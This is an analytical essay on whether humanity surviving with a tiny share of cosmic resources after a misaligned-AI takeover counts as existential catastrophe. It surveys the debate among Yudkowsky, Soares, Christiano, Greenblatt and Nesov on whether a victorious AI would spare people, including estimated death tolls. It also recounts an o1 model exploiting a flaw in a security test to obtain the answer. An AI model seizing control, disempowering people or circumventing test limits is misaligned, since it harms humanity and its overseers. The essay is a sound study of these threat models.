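# Whether humanity keeping a small share of cosmic resources still counts as existential catastrophe

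## The scenario and the size of the share

Misaligned AI is artificial intelligence whose goals differ from what its makers, or humanity, intended. In an AI takeover, a misaligned AI gains effectively all power over the future without human agreement. People usually picture this ending in human extinction, but the AI could also spare the people it has defeated, leave them a planet or a star system, and keep everything else for good. Humans would go on living there, perhaps very well.

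An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by extinction or by permanently closing off most of what humanity could have achieved. Extinction clearly qualifies, but survival with only a small share of cosmic resources is harder to classify, because humanity still exists and nearly all of the space it might have grown into is gone. Philosophers word the definition in several ways, and the wording affects whether this case counts. The condition is usually called permanent disempowerment, meaning that humans survive but can never regain a significant say over the future beyond their own domain.

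### Why the rest of the universe comes into it

Writers on the long-term future speak of a cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. This stock is finite and, as far as anyone knows, unclaimed.

The resources humanity could ever reach are finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so even light sent today will never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that, under the standard cosmological model, light leaving Earth now can eventually reach only what currently lies within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, and about three of them become unreachable every year. In roughly 150 billion years, the only galaxies still within reach will be the 55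 in the Local Group, the small cluster that includes the Milky Way.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation able to work freely in one solar system could quickly begin settling every galaxy within reach. In their plan, machines take the planet Mercury apart over about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm powers launchers, which fire self-copying probes at every reachable galaxy. Each probe that arrives builds more probes and settles its new galaxy. If the probes launch at 80% of the speed of light and brake with fusion rockets, the whole launch uses about six hours of the swarm's output. The plan depends on machines that nobody has built, above all a replicator weighing 30 grams. But even with a replicator of 500 tonnes, the same launch takes about 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic timescale.

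Ownership may then depend on who arrives first. In the 2025 Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the first period of settlement will capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available. They think this period could begin within years or decades if AI drives very fast industrial growth. They also suggest that a star system may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first arrivals would keep what they take. A takeover on one planet could therefore settle who owns billions of galaxies, and a promise to leave humans that planet would not entitle them to any of the rest.

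### The test case

A protected domain is the region or resources that an AI permanently leaves to humans while it controls everything else. The retained share is that domain as a fraction of the cosmic endowment.

Real takeovers, if any happen, would be messy. To judge the share itself it helps to fix everything else in humanity's favour and see what complaint remains. So in the test case humans keep a secure domain for good, live well in it and govern it, while an AI holds the rest. Each of these assumptions can fail on its own:

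| What the test case assumes | A variant that drops the assumption |
|---|---|
| The people alive at the takeover live through it | The AI kills them and later rebuilds a human population from genetic and cultural records |
| The domain is a physical place with biological humans in it | Humans continue only as uploads, minds copied from brains and run on computers |
| People live well | People live in poverty, or under tight caps on births, energy or knowledge |
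| People govern themselves | The AI keeps people comfortable and runs their affairs for them |
| Tenure is secure | The AI, or some successor to it, may shrink the domain or take it back |
| The division is final | Humans may later bargain or grow their way to more |

Forethought's "common-sense utopia" is a convenient standard for how well people live in the test case. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. They have a choice of cultures, no war, a restored natural world and very little animal suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this scenario, which involves no takeover, to ask how much a lovely but small society would miss out on, treating it as confined to the solar system. The test case is the same society, except that an AI holds everything beyond it. If someone is content with the common-sense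 utopia but appalled by the test case, the size of humanity's share cannot be the reason, since it is the same in both. They must object to who holds the rest, or to how the holder came to have it.

The test case doesn't specify what the AI does with its part of the resources. It might fill the galaxies with flourishing minds, with machinery that feels nothing, or with suffering. On some moral views the difference matters enormously, so it would be a mistake to settle by definition whether the scenario is an existential catastrophe.

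The variant in which people are uploaded changes the case more than it seems to. Once people are programs, their protected domain can be a guaranteed share of computing power, wherever the computers are, rather than a place. It can also be tiny. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 100 terabytes would record the connections in a human brain, and that a diamond built from two kinds of carbon atom, the densest storage they consider reasonable to imagine, would hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. About 130 grams of this diamond would therefore hold such records for everyone now alive. A stored mind does nothing until something runs it, but an AI could truthfully say that it had preserved humanity while giving it only this diamond. People also disagree about whether an upload is the same person as the original, and anyone who thinks it is not will count this variant as extinction.

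Secure tenure is also a stronger assumption than it sounds. If the chance that the AI revokes the domain is the same every year, it has to stay below about 7 in 10 billion for the domain to have even odds of lasting a billion years. An annual risk of one in a million would seem superb for any human institution, but it gives an expected tenure of a million years and almost no hope of a billion. Keeping the domain "for good" therefore requires a near-guarantee that the AI's aims, and those of whatever it later turns itself into, never drift on this point.

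The Sun is slowly brightening and will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years unless somebody intervenes, whereas the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. If humans received only Earth, with no right to move or do engineering in space, their share would be long-lasting but temporary. In the test case, humans should therefore be free to do whatever their domain's own resources permit.

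### How large the endowment is

Forethought uses figures of 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars, both consistent with Ord's. From a recent estimate of galaxy density, Ord calculates that the 16.5-billion-light-year sphere contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, then rounds up to 20 billion because the density is so uncertain. For stars, Ord gives only a range, from 10²¹ to 10²³, with 10²² in the middle.

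A smaller count, about 4 billion galaxies, also appears in discussions of permanent disempowerment. Armstrong and Sandberg give the exact figure as 4.13 billion. Two differences in method explain nearly all of the gap, so it does not reflect any great disagreement about astronomy.

One difference is that Ord's sphere extends as far as light can travel, while Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how far a probe can travel if it leaves at 99% of the speed of light and then coasts. The expansion of space gradually slows the probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so it covers about 13.3 billion light years instead of 16.5. Because volume scales with the cube of distance, the smaller sphere has only a little over half the volume of the larger. The other difference is that Armstrong and Sandberg include only "bright" galaxies, about 170 billion in the observable universe, while Ord includes 400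 billion. Each difference lowers their count by roughly a factor of two relative to Ord's, and his rounding accounts for the rest of the gap.

Speed affects the size of the endowment far more than this accounting does. At 80% of the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting probes reach about 760 million galaxies, and at 50% only about 120 million. Ord points out that a ship that keeps re-accelerating to hold a steady 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light can. The size of the endowment, "what could in principle be reached", therefore depends on engines that do not exist.

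If the expansion of space does not keep accelerating as the standard model predicts, Ord's limits may not apply. If aliens are already spreading through part of the region, some of the endowment is already taken. The figure of 20 billion galaxies is best treated as a ceiling for an otherwise empty universe under current cosmology. An error of a factor of five, or even a hundred, would make little difference to the shares below, which span about thirty powers of ten.

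### A table of shares

The table covers five possible domains and measures each share in two ways, by number of stars or galaxies and by starlight. Ord puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the Milky Way's at 4 × 10³⁷ and the affectable universe's at 4 × 10⁴⁶. The last column gives each domain's power per person, based on the 8.2 billion people whom the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects for July 2026.

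| Protected domain | Retained share, by count | Retained share, by starlight | Power in watts | Power per person alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 5 × 10⁻³² | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 21 megawatts |
| One star, the Sun | 1 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ watts |
| One galaxy, the Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ watts |
| 1% of the endowment | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁴⁴ | 5 × 10³⁴ watts |
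| 50% of the endowment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10³⁶ watts |

The two share columns differ because the Sun and the Milky Way are both brighter than average. Ord's totals imply that the average galaxy gives off about a twentieth of the Milky Way's light, and the average star about a hundredth of the Sun's. Part of the gap for stars is real, because most stars are small and dim, but part probably comes from the star count, which could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. A domain of one star is a hundred times larger as a share of light than as a share of stars, but at one part in 10²⁰ it is still unlikely to change anyone's mind about such a domain.

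Starlight may be the wrong measure of the share. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can give up 5.7% of its mass. A very advanced civilisation might therefore draw fifty or more times as much energy from the same material. If both humanity and the AI did this, humanity's fraction would not change. The fraction would fall if the AI could also use the thin gas between galaxies, and the dark matter and dark energy that nobody yet knows how to use. The affectable universe contains mass and energy equivalent to about 10⁵³ kilograms, and the Sun is about 2 parts in 10²³ of that.

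The rows are very unevenly spaced, which the phrase "a small share" hides. A domain of one star is more than two billion times as large as a domain of Earth's sunlight. One galaxy is around a hundred billion times larger again, and 1% is 200 million galaxies. An AI that leaves humanity 1% is vastly more generous than one that leaves it the Earth, and arguments that work for one of these grants may fail for the other.

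The shares in the lower rows are tiny compared with what humanity loses anyway as the universe expands. Expansion puts three galaxies a year out of humanity's reach whether or not any AI exists, so waiting a year to set out would lose more galaxies than a galaxy-sized protected domain contains.

### How much a tiny share can be

All that is the view from outside. From inside the domain, things look very different.

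Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,360 watts per square metre, according to NASA Earth Observatory. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with an area of about 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the planet intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant* arrives at nearly the same total, 1.75 × 10¹⁷, and puts it at 0.000000045% of what the Sun emits. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors and left a gap for Earth would be giving up about one part in two billion of one star's light. (Whether it would bother is a separate matter.)

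The sunlight through that gap comes to about 21 megawatts per person for a population of 8.2 billion. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that world energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 trillion watts, or 2.3 kilowatts per person. The sunlight is about 9,000 times greater, and the ratio is higher still with Ord's figure for humanity's power, 12 trillion watts.

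Nobody could use the full 21 megawatts, because clouds and ice reflect part of the sunlight, forests and crops need some of it, and capturing all of it would leave the ground dark. But even 1% would be 210 kilowatts each, about ninety times what the average person uses today. The hundred billion people of the common-sense utopia would each have 1.7 megawatts before such deductions, more than 700 times today's average. People on a protected Earth would therefore not be poor for lack of energy. If they were poor, it would be because of the terms of the grant or how they ran the planet.

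If humanity kept the whole Sun, each person now alive could claim about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 2,500 times the power that all of humanity uses today. Yet the Sun would be only 10⁻²² of cosmic resources. If humanity kept the Milky Way, which has about 250 billion stars by Armstrong and Sandberg's count, everyone could have thirty stars.

An obvious reply is that needs grow. The Energy Institute reports that energy supply rose by 1.7% in 2025. If humans kept up that rate, they would need all of Earth's sunlight in about 540 years and all of the Sun's output in about 1,800. This is a fair point against the claim that one star is obviously plenty for ever, but it is a weaker argument for needing the other galaxies than it first appears. At the same rate, and ignoring travel time, people would use up the entire affectable universe in about 4,600 years. Steady percentage growth exhausts any finite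 domain quite soon, and multiplying the resources by 10²⁰ adds fewer than three thousand years. Growth at that pace must eventually stop in either case, though the size of humanity's share affects how many people there are, and how much they have, when it does.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

So the same grant is a tiny fraction of cosmic resources but an enormous amount in absolute terms. People who argue about whether it would be a catastrophe often talk past one another, partly because some focus on the fraction and others on the amount, and partly because they treat three questions with separate answers as one.

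The table gives shares of resources, which may differ from shares of value. On a linear view, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used well, so a domain with a 10⁻²² share of resources can hold at most about a 10⁻²² share of the value. The total view, which ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing regardless of who has it, is usually linear in practice because twice the resources can support twice as many happy lives. On a bounded view, value approaches an upper limit, so further resources eventually add almost nothing. If the limit is low enough, a single well-run star system might come close to it, and losing the other galaxies would then reduce value only slightly.

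In the test case, nobody in the domain need be worse off than they are today, and most could be far better off. The loss is mainly of lives that never begin. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through how they affect particular people, and failing to create extra happy people harms nobody, even if there would have been unimaginably many of them, with splendid lives. On a self-determination view, a people's control over its own future matters in itself, apart from its wellbeing, so humanity as a whole may have lost something grave even if each of its members is thriving.

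Whether the word "catastrophe" fits depends on a definition, which is stated in terms of potential. A person can consistently apply the term because nearly all of humanity's potential has gone, and still feel that the people in the domain have on balance been lucky. It is just as consistent to think the loss immense but the word wrong, because in ordinary English a catastrophe is something that its survivors would notice.

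Who loses, how much of the resources they lose, and how much value is lost are separate questions. The fact that everyone in the domain is happy bears on who loses but doesn't settle how much was lost. Knowing that they kept one part in 10²² of the resources settles the amount of value only if we assume that value is proportional to resources.

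## Whether an AI that took everything else would leave humans a share

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Some people conclude from figures like this that humans would be safe, because an AI that owned everything else would not need Earth. The usual reply is that the AI would still need a reason to give up even that little. Since 2023, a small group of AI researchers has debated, mainly on the forum LessWrong, whether an AI would have such a reason and how strong it would have to be.

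### Why a low price is not enough

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because the amount is small. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at every kind of thinking. Yudkowsky compares Earth's fraction of the Sun's light, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, to the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks. He might spend it on something he wanted, but the size of his fortune would explain almost nothing about why he bought it.

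An AI that wanted to keep humans alive would need little solar power to do it. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would power all 8 billion people. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Trade with the AI would protect Earth only if humans could turn Earth's sunlight into more of what the AI wants than the AI could itself, which would be odd if the AI is better at everything. The economic theorem of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the faster country needs 26 hours and the slower one 50. If the faster country makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, the hours fall to 25 and 45. But the theorem only compares trading with not trading, and assumes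 that both countries keep their land. It doesn't cover the case where the stronger one would gain more by seizing the other's. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but their labour was often worth less than their hay.

All this assumes an AI that always wants more energy. Yudkowsky expects such an AI partly because companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training for that rewards persistence. He cites a security test in which the software that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a second flaw in the test setup, started the software itself and got it to output the answer. He argues that if a company's AI settled for one solar panel, the company would count that as a failure and build another AI. He also argues that an AI with a hundred goals needs only one that more energy would always serve a little better. Such an AI would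 lose energy it could use by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for Earth, but one of its other ninety-nine goals might still favour humans.

Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI wholly indifferent to people could harvest the biosphere as well as the Sun. Burning the biosphere early would speed up whatever it did next, and Earth would freeze anyway once the AI's solar collectors enclosed the Sun. It would also have a motive unrelated to energy, because people who had just built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to take humans apart than to police them forever.

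The policing argument looks weak once an AI has already won. A commenter replied to Soares that assigning several superintelligent guards to every living person would take few resources compared with keeping that person fed. The worry about a rival makes more sense during the takeover, when the AI may not yet be strong enough to risk sparing humans.

Soares also argues that an AI that did care slightly about humans might satisfy that preference with something other than humans living well. He compares this to people who decide to preserve a natural environment and then remove the animal suffering from it, or alter it to suit their own taste. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way might end up with an improved replica.

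### What sparing people would cost

Replying beneath Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing everyone. Nearly all of that gain would come from avoiding delay. An AI that industrialised as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill people as a by-product, and he thinks that keeping Earth habitable would slow it by closer to a month than a year.

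Ord's astronomical figures allow a rough check of Christiano's range. If the expansion of space puts three of 20 billion galaxies out of reach each year, a month's delay forfeits a quarter of a galaxy, or about one part in 80 billion, which falls within that range. The Sun is 10⁻²² of the endowment by number of stars, so a month's delay forfeits as much as giving up roughly a hundred billion stars. An AI that spares humans is therefore mainly giving up time, and leaving them the rest of the solar system as well would add almost nothing to its loss.

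Christiano argues that when so few resources are at stake, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

He still gives AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions, but he thinks indifference is a less likely cause than several others. A weak AI may kill people to win, or to carry out its threats. An AI may also have preferences that conflict directly with human survival, such as wanting Earth in particular for a data centre. He thinks the most likely cause is war between AIs. A whole civilisation of AIs would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but a single AI could lose nearly everything if its rivals didn't wait.

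### Pseudokindness

Christiano and Soares then argued about how likely the slight preference is. Christiano used "kindness" narrowly, to mean a willingness to spend resources on getting existing weak creatures what they want. Soares thought the ordinary word had too many other connotations, so he substituted "pseudokindness". An agent has more of it the larger the fraction of its resources it would spend this way.

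Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and Christiano thinks they would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to the preferences of weaker creatures. Anyone confident that AIs will devote less than a trillionth must think them a million times less kind. He thinks AIs might acquire a little kindness because they learn by imitating human writing and their developers reward them for seeming kind. A mind with many varied preferences also has many chances for one of them to be kind, and competition would not weed out a preference that uses only a trillionth of the mind's resources. He grants that evolution shaped human drives while humans were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. If that training often made kindness a serious handicap, it would eventually remove it.

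Humans are only one species, so how they treat animals is weak evidence of how an AI would treat humans, and they also run factory farms. Other participants objected that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. This is a weaker reason to expect an AI to harm humans than it seems, because people farm animals for something they want, and a superintelligence would want nothing that only humans could supply. But the treatment of animals does show that a little kindness can coexist with a great deal of harm.

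Soares considered what form an AI's concern for humans might take. He wrote that he might satisfy the preferences of every fish if it cost $5, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might likewise care slightly about what people want, but choose a similar option that it likes better. Or it might grant people's wishes literally, in which case only the most careful people would come through unharmed.

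Christiano thought this greatly overstated how delicate kindness is. He argued that ordinary people who try to help a creature and discover that it hates the help will try something else. They don't need a perfect theory of its interests to avoid doing something it considers as bad as murder. Soares answered that people might never object, because they could agree to each step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. The exchange moved Soares slightly towards thinking that an AI might warp existing humans instead of killing them.

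In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might keep people apart so that they can't kill one another, and let them ruin themselves with ill-chosen wishes. It might build a small habitable world that grants spiteful and vengeful wishes as faithfully as loving ones, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for worms. They offer these as illustrations and doubt that an AI would get even this far. In a companion answer, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they accept that survival is possible but call extinction overwhelmingly more likely.

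A superintelligence could work out which of these arrangements people would hate, but the important question is whether it would care. Christiano makes a good case that, at least among humans, it isn't extremely rare to care about others in a way that involves consulting them. But even if we knew that an AI cared about us a little, we would know very little about what the domain it protected for us would be like.

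### Greenblatt's estimate

From these considerations, Ryan Greenblatt guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that, if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of people die in expectation and the chance of human extinction is about 25%. These figures are his judgements, based on inputs nobody has measured, and he describes the notes as low-effort work on a very speculative subject.

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion, which would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent that. Keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks it would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually have. He gives perhaps an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. That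 leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

A small motive could fail because the AI is so impatient that a month matters greatly to it, or because rival AIs are racing and can't agree on a pause. The AI may also never act on the motive, as people and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities. Greenblatt sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of these obstacles. After allowing for that, and for AIs that don't want rapid expansion at all, he arrives at the estimate in the first row below.

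| Cause of death, given a takeover | Greenblatt's guess about deaths | His guess about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants people dead, or changed in ways as bad as death | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die in expectation | 5% |

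The last column adds up to 24%, close to his overall figure of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes. This adds about another quarter of humanity to the expected death toll, bringing it to about half.

Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI alters them beyond recognition without their informed consent, or uploads them when they would still object on reflection. He doesn't count people as dead if they accept being uploaded, so some of his survivors may have no bodies. He counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. The test case also requires that people live well, govern themselves and keep their domain for good. Each of these conditions would make it less likely than the 75% chance he gives for avoiding extinction, and he doesn't estimate by how much.

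In the discussion that followed, he became somewhat more pessimistic. He put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%, and said that much depended on how extinction was defined.

### A fixed fraction or a weak preference

One commenter thought Greenblatt had the argument backwards, and that an AI that cared slightly about humans would by default leave them nothing. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

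If an AI values each galaxy it uses at 1 and humanity's survival at *w*, whether it spares people depends on the size of *w*. Sparing them would delay it by a month, which would lose it a quarter of a galaxy. If it could otherwise use *G* galaxies, its total is *G* if it kills everyone and *G* − 0.25 + *w* if it doesn't, so it spares them only if *w* is greater than 0.25. Humanity's survival must therefore matter more to it than whatever else it could do with roughly a hundred billion stars. If *w* were a millionth, the AI would kill everyone even though it would prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them.

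Suppose the AI devotes a fixed fraction of whatever it has to the people it finds. If the fraction is a billionth and the AI has 20 billion galaxies, it can devote 20 galaxies to them, eighty times what it would lose over the month. In a larger universe that amount grows in proportion, so the prospect of one more galaxy never outweighs the AI's concern for them.

Greenblatt says he means the kind of caring that a person keeps after discovering that they are enormously rich. He thinks it fairly natural, and suggests that even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critic replied that this describes humans well, and minds that work like a parliament of competing interests, but is a bad fit for systems trained by trial and reward. Another commenter thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be insensitive to scale, since that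 insensitivity would cripple it at many other tasks. A third suggested that an AI might care about people a little but care just as much about an immense number of other things, so that humanity never gets priority.

Neither side can settle this by pointing to the size of the share, because a billionth of cosmic resources is negligible to an AI that thinks in fractions but enormous to one that counts galaxies. Evidence about how trained AIs' preferences behave as the stakes grow would help, but both sides argue mostly from analogy with humans. A restraint on harming whoever is already there would also protect people, even if the AI set aside no resources for them, much as someone who wouldn't murder a neighbour for a house usually hasn't compared the neighbour's value with the value of the house.

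### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them alive if someone else offered it something in return. Greenblatt gives this more weight than the AI's own kindness, perhaps 60% to 40%, but isn't very confident in the split.

In the simplest version, the AI meets aliens who value human life and have something to offer in return. In a stranger version, which decision theorists call acausal trade, two parties who can never communicate may each do what the other wants if each can predict that the other will reciprocate. For example, a distant civilisation that kept control of its own AIs might set aside resources for whatever an AI like this one wants, on condition that such AIs spare their makers. Christiano describes a variant in which the distant civilisation runs simulated AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and rewards those that behave kindly. An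 AI that really has won can't then be sure that it isn't in such a simulation, so it has a reason to spare humans as a precaution, which would take few of its resources.

Greenblatt later put the chance that trade would give AIs enough incentive at about 75%, if they care about this kind of trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. Both conditions are demanding. The AI would also have to work this out before its factories killed everyone.

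Soares replied to Greenblatt that selling backups of humans to aliens looked like a narrow and specific outcome to rate above 50%. He also expects that most ways of doing it would involve a step that ordinary people would call death. (He therefore sees no need to mention it when warning the public, which is a dispute of its own.)

A commenter argued that some buyers might want a flourishing human society with a star of its own, but others might prefer an untouched copy from the moment of takeover, or specimens for study. An AI that didn't yet know what buyers wanted would do best to store people, since it could revive the stored minds for buyers who wanted a living society and deliver them as they were to the rest. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that humans considered as bad as death. He may be right, but the AI would still have to decide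 what to do with people while it waited for bids.

### Survival with a sliver as the default

The LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov argued in 2025 that AI development, on its current course, is likely to leave humanity permanently disempowered but with good living conditions. He put the chance of extinction at only about one in five.

Nesov assumes that training on human writing and partly successful alignment efforts will give AIs at least a slight regard for humanity. He compares it to the regard that humans would probably have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People would save the octopuses from extinction if doing so were perfectly safe and took almost no resources, but they wouldn't give them most of the galaxy.

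Nesov then argues that a mature superintelligence would already have solved medicine, engineering and administration, so it would need only matter and energy to give humans good lives. If it kept humans at all, it would have no reason to make them miserable, because unlike a farmer or a conqueror, it would have nothing to extract from them. But matter is finite, and the AI couldn't use whatever humans held, so he expects them to live well on a tiny share of resources. He adds that the first AIs able to advance technology without human help might fear a superintelligence they couldn't align, and might hold off building one until they could. Their slight regard for humans would then have a better chance of surviving in whatever came next.

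He also responds to the $77 comparison by arguing that a billionaire turns down countless requests of that size because granting them all would be ruinous. There is only one humanity, and it is the species that made the AI, so an AI could grant its request without having to grant billions of similar ones.

A critic objected that the outcome depends on a fragile balance, since an AI that valued humans slightly less would let them die and one that valued them slightly more would share power. The balance isn't very fragile if the AI divides resources by fractions. A month's delay would lose it about one part in 80 billion, and a 1% share, which would still leave humans a small minority, is 800 million times as much. Any degree of regard between those two levels gives roughly Nesov's result. The objection is stronger for an AI that weighs humanity against individual galaxies, because humans would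 get nothing if its regard were slightly too weak to justify the month's delay.

The argument that an AI would leave humans a share depends mostly on the premise that it would care about them at least slightly, as Nesov acknowledges. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that premise, and nobody has shown that such care would persist from today's AIs to their distant successors. Still, several people who have thought hard about takeover give human survival a substantial chance, and none of the arguments for extinction rules it out.

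### What each motive would leave

Greenblatt ranks three ways of sparing people by how much they would set an AI back. Preserving Earth itself would set it back the most, and he thinks this would delay its expansion by less than three years and probably by less than one. Moving everyone into shelters while industry boils the oceans would set it back less. Uploading people would set it back the least, taking perhaps a trillionth of all resources, though he later noted that the saving may be small because rounding up and scanning people also takes time. An AI that wanted only to meet some minimum would choose the least demanding option that met it.

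| Motive | Likely domain | Where it may depart from the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for what living people want | A living planet, or shelters and later a new home | Uploading only for those who accept it; the takeover may already have killed many |
| A wish that humanity should continue in some form | Running uploads, or a population that the AI rebuilds later | The people alive at the takeover may die |
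| A liking for certain human traits | Altered people | The inhabitants may no longer want what humans want |
| Payment from other powers | Stored minds until a buyer appears, then whatever the buyer wants | Nobody in storage is living a life, and tenure depends on the deal |
| A restraint on harming whoever is already there | Existing people, left where they are | The AI may offer no help, and no protection from one another |

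Greenblatt agrees that an uploaded mind that is stored but never run counts as dead, but he expects an AI that made uploads to run at least some of them, since running them would take almost no additional resources. An AI might also keep people only in altered form. One reader compared an AI's desire for humans to a child's wish for a pet, which a plush toy can satisfy. The toy is cheaper and never runs away, and an AI might have similar reasons to prefer a simplified human.

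The resources an AI would give up limit the size of the humans' domain less than one might expect. Once an AI has accepted the delay needed to keep people alive, leaving them a whole star adds almost nothing to its losses, so an AI that confined them to crowded shelters forever would not be doing it to save resources. Leaving them a second galaxy would add much more. By Ord's figures, giving up a galaxy is equivalent to four months' delay, so an AI that cared only enough to wait a month would not do it.

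## What definitions of existential catastrophe imply about a retained share

Suppose an AI leaves humans a star system, for whatever motive, and they live well there permanently. The standard definitions of existential catastrophe all seem to cover this case, because one star is a tiny part of what humanity could have had. But each definition covers it only under certain conditions, which are easy to miss because the usual examples are extinction, collapse and tyranny.

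### The words that decide the case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002. *Existential Risks* included any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Losing all but one part in 10²² of the reachable stars for ever is surely drastic. In one type of outcome, which Bostrom called a "crunch", human life continues but people never develop into something beyond present humanity. In another, a "shriek", people do develop further but achieve only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One of his examples of a shriek is a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its faulty goals. An AI that forbade people to enhance themselves would produce a crunch. The test case, where people may do whatever their own resources permit, is closer to a shriek.

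Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the wording to the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the "potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" makes the definition depend on a value judgement. Even a civilisation with near-maximal technology can suffer what he calls a flawed realization, if it can never achieve more than a small part of the value it could otherwise have achieved. A humanity left with one star meets that condition if value is linear in resources. But if value is bounded, one star may be enough to achieve much of it. The definition then doesn't apply, however many galaxies the AI has taken.

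The same article contains a grid that seems to imply the opposite. Bostrom places existential risks where a harm affects nearly all future generations and is at least "crushing", which he explains as death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. In the test case nobody dies and most people live better than anyone does now, so it is not a catastrophe under the grid, although it is under the definition. His examples suggest that the definition should take precedence, since he is willing to call even a future with vast numbers of very happy minds flawed if it lacks some other crucial ingredient.

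Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Read strictly, "destruction" might mean that no potential is left, in which case keeping a thriving star system would not count as an existential catastrophe. Ord doesn't seem to mean that, since he told the Los Angeles Review of Books that a collapse leaving people as foragers for ever would narrow humanity's potential "to very meager options". The test case still doesn't fit neatly into his categories. It isn't extinction or collapse, and his remaining category is an unrecoverable dystopia, a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Life in the domain is not terrible, and it has little value only in comparison with what might have been.

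Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed a different definition, "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability, and by value they mean whatever we care about. Their example is a totalitarian regime from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. It is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because the loss may not be permanent. Under theirs, it is one as soon as the regime takes over, because most of the expected value is lost at that point.

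Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which deals with AI takeover, counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it "drastically reduces the value of the trajectories" that civilisation might realistically follow. A separate premise is that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be such an event. Carlsmith thinks this premise is true, but grants that someone who expected misaligned AIs to create a good future could reject it.

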